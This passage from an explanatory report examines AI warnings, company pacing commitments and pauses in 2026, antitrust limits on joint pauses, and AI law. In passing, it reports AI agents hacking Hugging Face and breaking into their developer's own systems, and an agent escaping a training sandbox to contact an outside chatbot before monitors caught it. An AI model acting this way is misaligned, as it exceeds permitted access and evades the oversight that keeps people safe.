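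On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the post had 104 million views by the next day, though a view may mean only that the post appeared on someone's screen.

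Companies usually play down statements like Coxon's, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His statements made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

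Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), followed on September 12. In it he complained that earlier warnings had led critics to accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Amodei's main rivals backed the call within a day, according to Martin.

This looks like Kuran's model, in which one person speaks and the others follow. Hubinger's post supports that reading, because it presented the fear as one he and his colleagues already held. Amodei's essay supports a different reading, because he wrote that he had changed his mind over the past few months in response to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Both accounts are probably partly right. The heads of the leading companies had already made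 their worry public by signing the extinction statement in 2023, but now they were asking for something that could cost them money. AI shares fell after the weekend's announcements.

The norm persisted. During the week of Coxon's resignation, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming elections, and Trump's "hoax" posts followed days later. Trump had softened by early November, when Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Executives who warn about AI also face low public trust. Only 24% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

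Yudkowsky's prediction has therefore held up only in part. People did react publicly before anyone had built superintelligence, but their reaction did not establish common knowledge of a danger, since the president denied that there was one. Americans have also begun to divide along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. If this trend continues, conservatives who worry about AI may fear being taken for liberals as well as for cranks.

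## When it is reasonable to discount an alarming claim

Nobody has time to investigate every alarming claim, so people need a way to decide which ones to ignore. Those who dismiss warnings about AI can give five respectable reasons. Earlier alarms about technology were often wrong, and the people raising this one may profit from it. Nobody can test the warnings, they draw attention away from harms that are already happening, and acting on a false alarm can be very damaging.

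### The record of past alarms

Predictions that machines would leave most people without work have so far been wrong. Many of them assumed that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every job a machine takes is permanently lost. Economists call this the lump of labour fallacy, because cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things, which somebody has to make. The policy analyst Adam Thierer has described a wider pattern of "technopanics", in which fear of a new technology goes far beyond the evidence. ITIF's *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism*, an essay from a technology think tank in Washington, predicts that fears about the end of work will keep failing "as long as human wants are not fully met".

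Unmet wants guarantee that people will buy more goods and services, but machines may produce those too. This objection doesn't depend on there being a fixed amount of work, so it doesn't commit the lump of labour fallacy.

A long safe record can also mislead. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) recalls the engineers who warned that seals on the space shuttle's boosters could fail. The shuttles had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's launch in January 1986. The night before that launch, the engineers argued for hours that the weather was too cold. Managers overruled them, the seals failed and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for one disaster in 100,000 flights, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The 24 safe flights couldn't settle who was right, because even at a risk of one in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79%.

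A long run of false alarms doesn't show that the next one will be false. If one in twenty alarms about new technology were correct, there would still be a 36% chance that twenty in a row were false. If a warning of extinction came true, nobody would be alive to record it. The comparison with Challenger is imperfect, as Price admits, because the engineers who warned about its boosters had designed them, while leading AI researchers disagree with one another about AI.

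### Speakers who gain from alarm

An AI company that calls its product dangerous also implies that the product is powerful, and a campaign group that frightens people may raise more money. Listeners are right to give such warnings less weight, and they can work out how much less with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. Suppose also that a chief executive would warn about the danger 90% of the time if it were real, and 80% of the time if it weren't, because fear helps sales. In 1,000 cases like this, the danger is real in 100, and the executive warns in 90 of them. The executive also warns in 720 of the other 900. The danger is therefore real in 90 of the 810 cases with a warning, or about 11%, so the warning should raise the listener's estimate by only about one percentage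 point.

Now suppose an employee gives up a well-paid job to say the same thing, and that there was a 20% chance she would do this if the danger were real and a 4% chance if it weren't.

| Speaker | Warnings in 100 cases with real danger | Warnings in 900 cases without it | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who profits from alarm | 90 | 720 | 11% |
| Employee who gives up her job | 20 | 36 | 36% |

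If an AI executive would warn of danger whatever the facts, a listener who put the risk at, say, 10% before the warning should still put it at 10% afterwards. Critics who go from "they profit from saying it" to "it's a hoax" go too far, because they treat the warning as evidence of safety. That would make sense only if executives were more likely to raise the alarm when there was no danger.

A resignation shows that an employee believes what she says, but she may be mistaken. Listeners also hear only about the people who resign. If 100 employees each had an independent 4% chance of resigning even when there was no danger, at least one would resign 98% of the time. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic would therefore be much stronger evidence if a fifth of his colleagues followed him.

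People who dismiss warnings may have interests too. Price advises decision-makers to expect attacks on the character of whoever brings bad news, and to ignore those attacks unless they bear on the person's credibility. Swoboda and colleagues add that many signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction were academics, politicians and others who may not share technology executives' interests.

Evidence that doesn't rely on anyone's word avoids the problem. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a report by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups that summer. In the first, the firm cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't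 heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them. However, the firm gives no sample sizes, and it also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not account for the whole change.

### Claims that nobody can test

Nobody would be left to confirm a forecast of human extinction, and a forecast without a date can never be proven wrong. Critics conclude that such claims aren't serious science. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares them to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction also counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it, however small, outweighs every other problem. Societies don't reason this way about asteroids, since they spend little on preventing an impact that could also wipe out humanity.

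It is reasonable to discount an alarming claim when the estimated risk is tiny, but the estimates for AI are not. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet destroys humanity's future at about one in a million per century. In the surveys behind Roussel and colleagues' race model, many AI researchers put the chance of a disaster on that scale from AI at 10% or more. Even if 10% were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a hundred times Ord's figure for asteroids and comets. These estimates are guesses, but Price points out that managers of novel risks always have to work with rough, contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

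Researchers can also test parts of the argument, such as whether models deceive their overseers, resist being switched off or break out of a test environment. Forecasts about jobs are even easier to check. By mid-2030, it will be clear whether AI has pushed unemployment to 10–20%, as Amodei said it could. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. If those workers are right on average, about a fifth of them will lose their jobs to it in that time, and losses that large would be easy to detect.

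Richards and colleagues argue that an AI could do without people only if machines ran the mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping, so each step towards that would be a checkpoint at which people could intervene. This is more useful than a flat denial, because it commits the critics to worrying once those steps occur. But a checkpoint helps only if people are willing to stop there, and each step might look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency. Richards and colleagues also infer from researchers' willingness to keep working, and their presumed dislike of nuclear-style regulation, that most of them consider extinction a distant prospect. That inference looks weaker now that so many employees of AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

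### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and Richards and colleagues fear that time spent on superintelligence will leave less for surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers. Some remedies could also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models, for instance, might keep dangerous ones out of circulation but make it harder to prevent monopolies.

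Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the public is distracted in this way. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The table shows how the first group's ratings differed from the control group's. Participants rated capability from 1 to 5, and impact and likelihood from 1 to 10.

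| Experiment | Participants | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.28 | Capability +0.18 |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Not reported | Impact −0.42, likelihood +0.36 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.25 | Capability +0.12, impact +0.11, likelihood +0.07 |

The frightening headlines made catastrophe seem more possible without consistently reducing concern about present harms. Only the drop of 0.42 in May favours the critics. It narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in June. Of the other figures for present harms, only the rise of 0.18 in February met that standard. Participants in every group of the June experiment considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

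The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, so they can't show how legislators divide their time or foundations their grants. The distraction argument could still be true of those groups. It is weakest for measures that address both kinds of harm. In Engagious' first round, participants supported six proposals whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The proposals in the firm's final script include mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for AI systems.

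### What fear does to an audience

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles, mostly about health, with 27,372 participants. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. The typical person who saw one ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61% of those who saw a milder message or none. The paper identified no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired, although critics of scare tactics often assume that frightened people panic or stop listening. High fear worked no better than moderate fear, but this comparison rests on only 21 samples.

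Frightening messages had a larger effect when they also told people that they could act or that acting would help (0.43, compared with 0.21 without such a statement). Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, later examined the two statements separately. Telling people that the remedy works increased the effect (0.35 compared with 0.18), but telling them that they could carry it out did not.

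Warnings about AI are at a disadvantage because they can't offer people a simple way to prevent loss of control, whereas a message about tetanus can recommend a vaccine. In Bigsby and Albarracín's data, messages about the environment and society, which are closer to AI than health messages are, had an effect size of only 0.06.

Experiments with messages about AI have found modest effects on opinion and smaller ones on action. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious politician's statement about AI, automation and the economy. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced one raised it by 4, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Almost 43% of all participants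 said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% did.

Making the danger seem closer may not make people take it more seriously. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and told some of them that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), support for retraining or a basic income hardly changed, and only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing a job. The researchers suggest that people may have found the later date more believable.

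Experts' views are also hard to change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that reading articles on AI safety raised their concern slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

Extinction may be a poor theme for a campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They work for campaign and communications organisations, so they have a professional interest in how such campaigns are run. They suggest that people recoil from reminders of death, but this fits poorly with Tannenbaum and colleagues' results, which did not support several of the same theory's predictions about messages that mention death. They also suggest that people struggle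 to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced, which fits better with the reaction to the Hugging Face story.

### The price of a false alarm

Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. An emergency room examines many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Because wrongly ignoring a threat of extinction would be the worst possible mistake, he wants people who would dismiss the threat to bear the heavier burden.

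This reasoning works well when the precaution does little harm, but some precautions kill people. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity and replaced much of the electricity by burning coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that this cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. Slowing AI could likewise delay medicines that would save lives.

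How much evidence a warning needs depends on what the speaker wants done about it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe would do $1,000 trillion of damage.

- A rule that makes companies report dangerous incidents might cost $100 million. It would be worth having if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in ten million.
- A one-year delay might cost $2 trillion in lost growth and late medicines. It would have to lower the chance by one in 500.

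Someone who finds the case for a delay unconvincing could still consistently support the reporting rule.

### Telling a warning from a scare tactic

Four questions help to separate a warning worth investigating from an attempt to frighten people.

- Does the speaker explain how the harm would come about? Clark did, with his example of the boat-racing game. Others can then look for the weak step in the argument.
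- Does the speaker give a probability and a date? Hubinger did, with more than 10% within a decade. Amodei's forecast about jobs had figures and dates, but he said only that AI "could" have these effects, which leaves him room to say he was never wrong.
- What would make the speaker withdraw the claim? People who warn about AI seldom say. One of them might promise, for example, to lower their estimate if several more generations of models showed no sign of deceiving their overseers in demanding tests.
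- Is the remedy in proportion to the evidence, and would it work? A speaker who demands a permanent worldwide ban needs a much better case than one who asks for inspections. Bigsby and Albarracín's results suggest that a remedy people believe in also makes the warning more persuasive.

By these standards, the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI was a poor warning. It said in a single sentence that mitigating the risk should be "a global priority", without giving a mechanism, probability or conditions. It showed that many experts were worried but did not explain why.

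Reassuring claims should answer the same questions as alarming ones. Trump answers none of them in his "hoax" posts. ITIF's essay gives a mechanism, that human wants are endless, but it also claims that fears about the end of work will always be wrong, which means no evidence could change its author's mind. Richards and colleagues do better because they give checkpoints for what would have to happen before readers should start to worry.

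## What companies can do by their own commitments

A company can promise in a safety policy to hold back a dangerous AI model, even if no law requires it to. The policy names the capabilities the company considers dangerous and the safeguards it will put in place before it trains or sells a model that has them. For example, the company might promise not to sell a model that can help build biological weapons until its filters reliably block requests for that help.

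The company that sets a safety policy usually also judges whether a model has crossed the policy's risk threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published policy, but the developer can still rewrite the policy. Companies therefore keep such promises mainly because breaking them would have consequences, such as losing employees who joined because of the promise or customers who relied on it.

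### How competition wears a promise down

Suppose a company has promised to delay a model for three months, and would lose $3 billion in staff, customers and reputation by breaking its word. If no rival has a comparable model, most customers wait and the delay costs $1 billion, so the company keeps its promise. If a rival is about to release one, many customers leave and the delay costs $6 billion, so the company breaks its promise, even though the model is just as dangerous as in the first case.

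In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also pull companies towards safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his rivals' motives. It is plausible for practices that hurt a company less than losing good researchers would, but a long delay could easily hurt it more.

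OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken rivals into account in their policies. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time.

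These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to relax its safeguards quietly, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because small increases from several companies can add up. Suppose a rival's release creates a 5% chance of severe harm each year, and OpenAI would add one percentage point by relaxing its own safeguards. OpenAI might call that increase too small to matter. If five companies reason the same way, together they double the risk.

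Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required safeguards to match each level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If the safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and outside review. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept in *Version 3.4* (July 2026).

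The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. That loss of trust matters even if the executive was right that pausing alone would achieve little. In an assurance game, a company holds back only if it expects its rivals to do the same, and it now has less reason to believe them when they say they will.

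Anthropic has since made a conditional offer, writing in June that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Such an offer suits an assurance game because rivals learn that Anthropic expects to match their restraint, and Anthropic loses little if they race. But if every company makes the same offer, they may all wait for another to stop first.

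### Promises and pauses in 2026

The table lists the main steps that companies and their staff took from July onwards. None of these steps gave a court or regulator the power to make a company hold back.

| Date | Who | What they promised, did or proposed | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,386 employees of AI companies | Asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing | None, as they promised nothing |
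| August 7 | OpenAI | Slowed work on its Astra model | OpenAI decided when to resume |
| September 12 | Anthropic | Promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company | Evaluators can report a breach |
| September 12–13 | Altman, Hassabis and Musk | Backed a slowdown | None |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Announced a pause in training and testing its most capable models | OpenAI decided when to resume |
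| September 29 | Six companies, with the White House | Promised internal controls, audits and board oversight | Auditors, without legal force |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Delayed training its next model | Evaluators can report a breach |
| November 30 | OpenAI | Proposed that developers agree on limits to superintelligence | Not specified |

The employees' statement said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked for those tools. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the government had recently restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some signatories wanted more, including John Schulman, who said in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

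That month's attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI a reason to act alone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the agents had been running with reduced safeguards and had also broken into some of the company's own systems. On August 7 OpenAI also announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both events as reasons for caution. By early September the company had introduced the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards and monitoring, Outlook Business reports. A threshold in OpenAI's own policy thus led to a slowdown, but the company released the model about a month later.

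Amodei's plan of September 12 had three steps, of which Anthropic could take only the first on its own. In that step, it promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei wrote that this would partly need government support for legal reasons. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

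Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Hassabis and Musk also supported slowing down, but this did not commit Google or xAI to a date or a limit.

OpenAI paused again after another accident. On September 20, an AI agent in a closed training environment found a way to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in about three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest models and said it would abandon that training run and start a new one. ChatGPT and the service for business customers kept running. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades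 OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. By October 23, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it was resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord currently creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine.

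On November 30, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

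Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

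By early December, companies had carried out or begun delays of about four to six weeks. Felstead cites a METR finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months, so six weeks is about a third of that doubling time. OpenAI was already resuming training before Anthropic's delay began, so the two companies did not pause at the same time. Anthropic did, however, delay a model nine months after dropping its promise to pause, even though the written promise it had left was weaker. A stronger promise might not have guaranteed the delay.

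### Why rivals may not be allowed to stop together

Companies that want to pause together face a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Under the "rule of reason", courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn some agreements, including most deals between competitors to limit what they produce, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way, since rivals would be agreeing not to develop or sell new products.

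The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers of similar models pause too. The table compares versions of that scheme with a pause required by law.

| Arrangement | Risk under competition law | Why a company would comply |
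|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Public pressure |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops its rivals | Its contract with the auditor |
| The companies agree to pause together | High | Its agreement with its rivals |
| A law requires every developer to pause | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Penalties set by the law |

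The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, are therefore also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A court might make an exception for catastrophic risks, which fall mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers, but companies can't count on it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A company that lost a case over a pause could owe three times the damages, and even a federal government that supported the pause couldn't prevent states or customers from suing.

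Congress could exempt safety work from competition law, perhaps modelling the exemption on the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, could also issue guidance that courts should judge such work by the rule of reason. An article in Lawfare recommends both. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into agreements between competitors, and by September Congress had a bill of the kind the companies wanted, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*.

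An antitrust exemption would remove the fear of lawsuits but wouldn't give companies a reason to keep the agreement. It could help indirectly by making penalties enforceable. Courts generally won't enforce an illegal contract, so rivals can't now rely on one that penalizes a company for breaking a pause. With an exemption, each could deposit $5 billion with a neutral party and forfeit it for cheating. This penalty would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game where each company does better by pausing, provided that somebody could detect cheating and that a company would gain less than $5 billion from it. The exemption would have to be narrow, because companies that may legally discuss when to release their models could also use the meetings to keep prices high.

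Some politicians and executives think the legal problem is an excuse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that companies were responsible for making their AI safe, and David Sacks told them to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, Saunders reports. Altman also said that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption. They are right about measures a company can take alone, including all the delays of 2026. But the agreed limits that Altman proposed in November would be in the riskier part of the table unless a government required or exempted them.

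### Investors and developers outside the agreement

Even a company with a legal right to pause has to answer to its investors. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion, according to Martin. At $1 trillion, a delay that lowers the share price by 1% costs shareholders $10 billion. Altman put off OpenAI's listing beyond 2026 because of its safety work, so the company avoids some of this pressure for now. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are allowed to weigh the public interest against profit. This protects them if they slow down, but investors may still prefer a faster rival.

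A pause among American companies would also leave out Chinese developers, none of which signed the White House accord. They are only months behind, partly because they train their models on the answers of American ones, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes. If they are six months behind and keep up their usual pace, a six-week American delay would use up about a quarter of the lead, and a six-month pause all of it. But the more they depend on copying, the more an American slowdown would slow them too.

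Open-weight models make this harder, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. A developer can't take back a model after releasing it, and users can remove its safeguards. A single powerful release could undo the restraint of every other developer and give OpenAI grounds to invoke its 2025 clause. Some companies that generally support safety measures disagree about open models. Nvidia signed the accord, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open models, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

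### Restraint, publicity or protection from competitors

The best evidence that companies are really holding back is what they have given up. OpenAI abandoned a training run and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, 北京商报 reports, and delayed its next model by at least six weeks. A company that only wanted attention could have published an essay instead. But OpenAI had just watched an agent escape from its training environment, so it might have paused to fix that security problem even if it had no wider worries about AI. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because Amodei said no specific security incident had prompted it.

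Neither company took a product off the market, whereas export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks earlier in 2026, according to Fortune. The 14-day waiting period is also mild. If Anthropic produced a new frontier model every three months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 15%, and probably less, because researchers could do other work in the meantime.

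Sceptics see companies' calls for a slowdown mainly as publicity. Critics of the July statement accused the signatories of virtue signalling and asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The July statement and OpenAI's November proposal fit this reading best, since neither required a company to do anything. But in a collective action problem, a company's refusal to slow down alone is weak evidence of insincerity. Rejecting a specific, verifiable agreement that its rivals had accepted would be stronger evidence, but no such agreement has yet been on offer. Support for a slowdown in general has also been easier to win than support for particular rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that by December his proposals to Congress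 had "met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Others think the leading companies want to protect their position. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently harm his competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but doesn't want the company winning it to decide the pace. Amodei himself says that one advantage of coordinated pacing is that it would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

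Whether a rule favours the leader depends on its design. If every company may improve its models only at a certain speed, the leader keeps its lead. A ceiling on capability makes the leader wait while the others catch up. Anthropic, which Karpf describes as ahead of OpenAI, has called for a speed limit, and OpenAI has called for ceilings, so each has proposed the kind of rule that would suit it better. This could be a coincidence, since there are safety arguments for both, but it is still a good reason to let someone other than the companies choose between them. The suspicion of self-interest applies much less to the steps that companies have taken alone, because a six-week delay at Anthropic gives its competitors six weeks to catch up.

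## What national law can do

A national law can make every AI developer in a country slow down at once, so none loses customers to a domestic rival that doesn't. A company's own promise binds only that company. With a law, developers also don't have to trust one another to slow down, provided that the penalty for breaking it outweighs the profit from racing ahead.

### How large a fine has to be

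In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, racing always gives a developer one point more than pausing. Suppose the government catches every developer who races and fines them two points.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A races | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B pauses, A now gets 3 by pausing and 2 by racing, and if B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 0 by racing. Pausing is better in both cases, so both developers pause and nobody pays the fine. For this to work, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed one point, as with the inspector in the first section.

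Existing fines may be too small to deter racing. Suppose one point is worth $1 billion. California's frontier AI law has a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, so a developer would have to commit more than 1,000 violations before racing became unprofitable. The European Union (EU) can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, which is enough if the company thinks its chance of being caught is above two-thirds. Neither law forbids racing, so this compares only the size of the fines.

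In an assurance game, a smaller fine can be enough. If a developer is certain to be fined half a point for not pausing, it has reason to pause once it is 25% confident that its rival will pause, rather than 50%. Each developer also knows that its rival faces the same fine.

### What developers must already do

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. But California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI. The table shows the main rules for developers as of December 2026.

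| Law | Status | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
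| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering certain services to the public | Set by other laws; regulators can suspend a service |

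California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Its full requirements apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than a set amount of computing power. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the state's attorney general can sue them for violating their own safety frameworks. But each developer writes its own framework, so a company can comply with the law while committing to very little. In November, California published recommendations that would have the state set minimum standards itself (Bureau of AI, *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect how other states and countries govern AI.

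The EU's rules go further by requiring developers of the most capable models to reduce risks as well as describe them. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. However, the rules apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. China's measures have a similar gap because they exempt systems not offered to the Chinese public. Chinese regulators examine many services before release, but mostly for forbidden content, which has little to do with loss of control.

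### Examining models before anyone uses them

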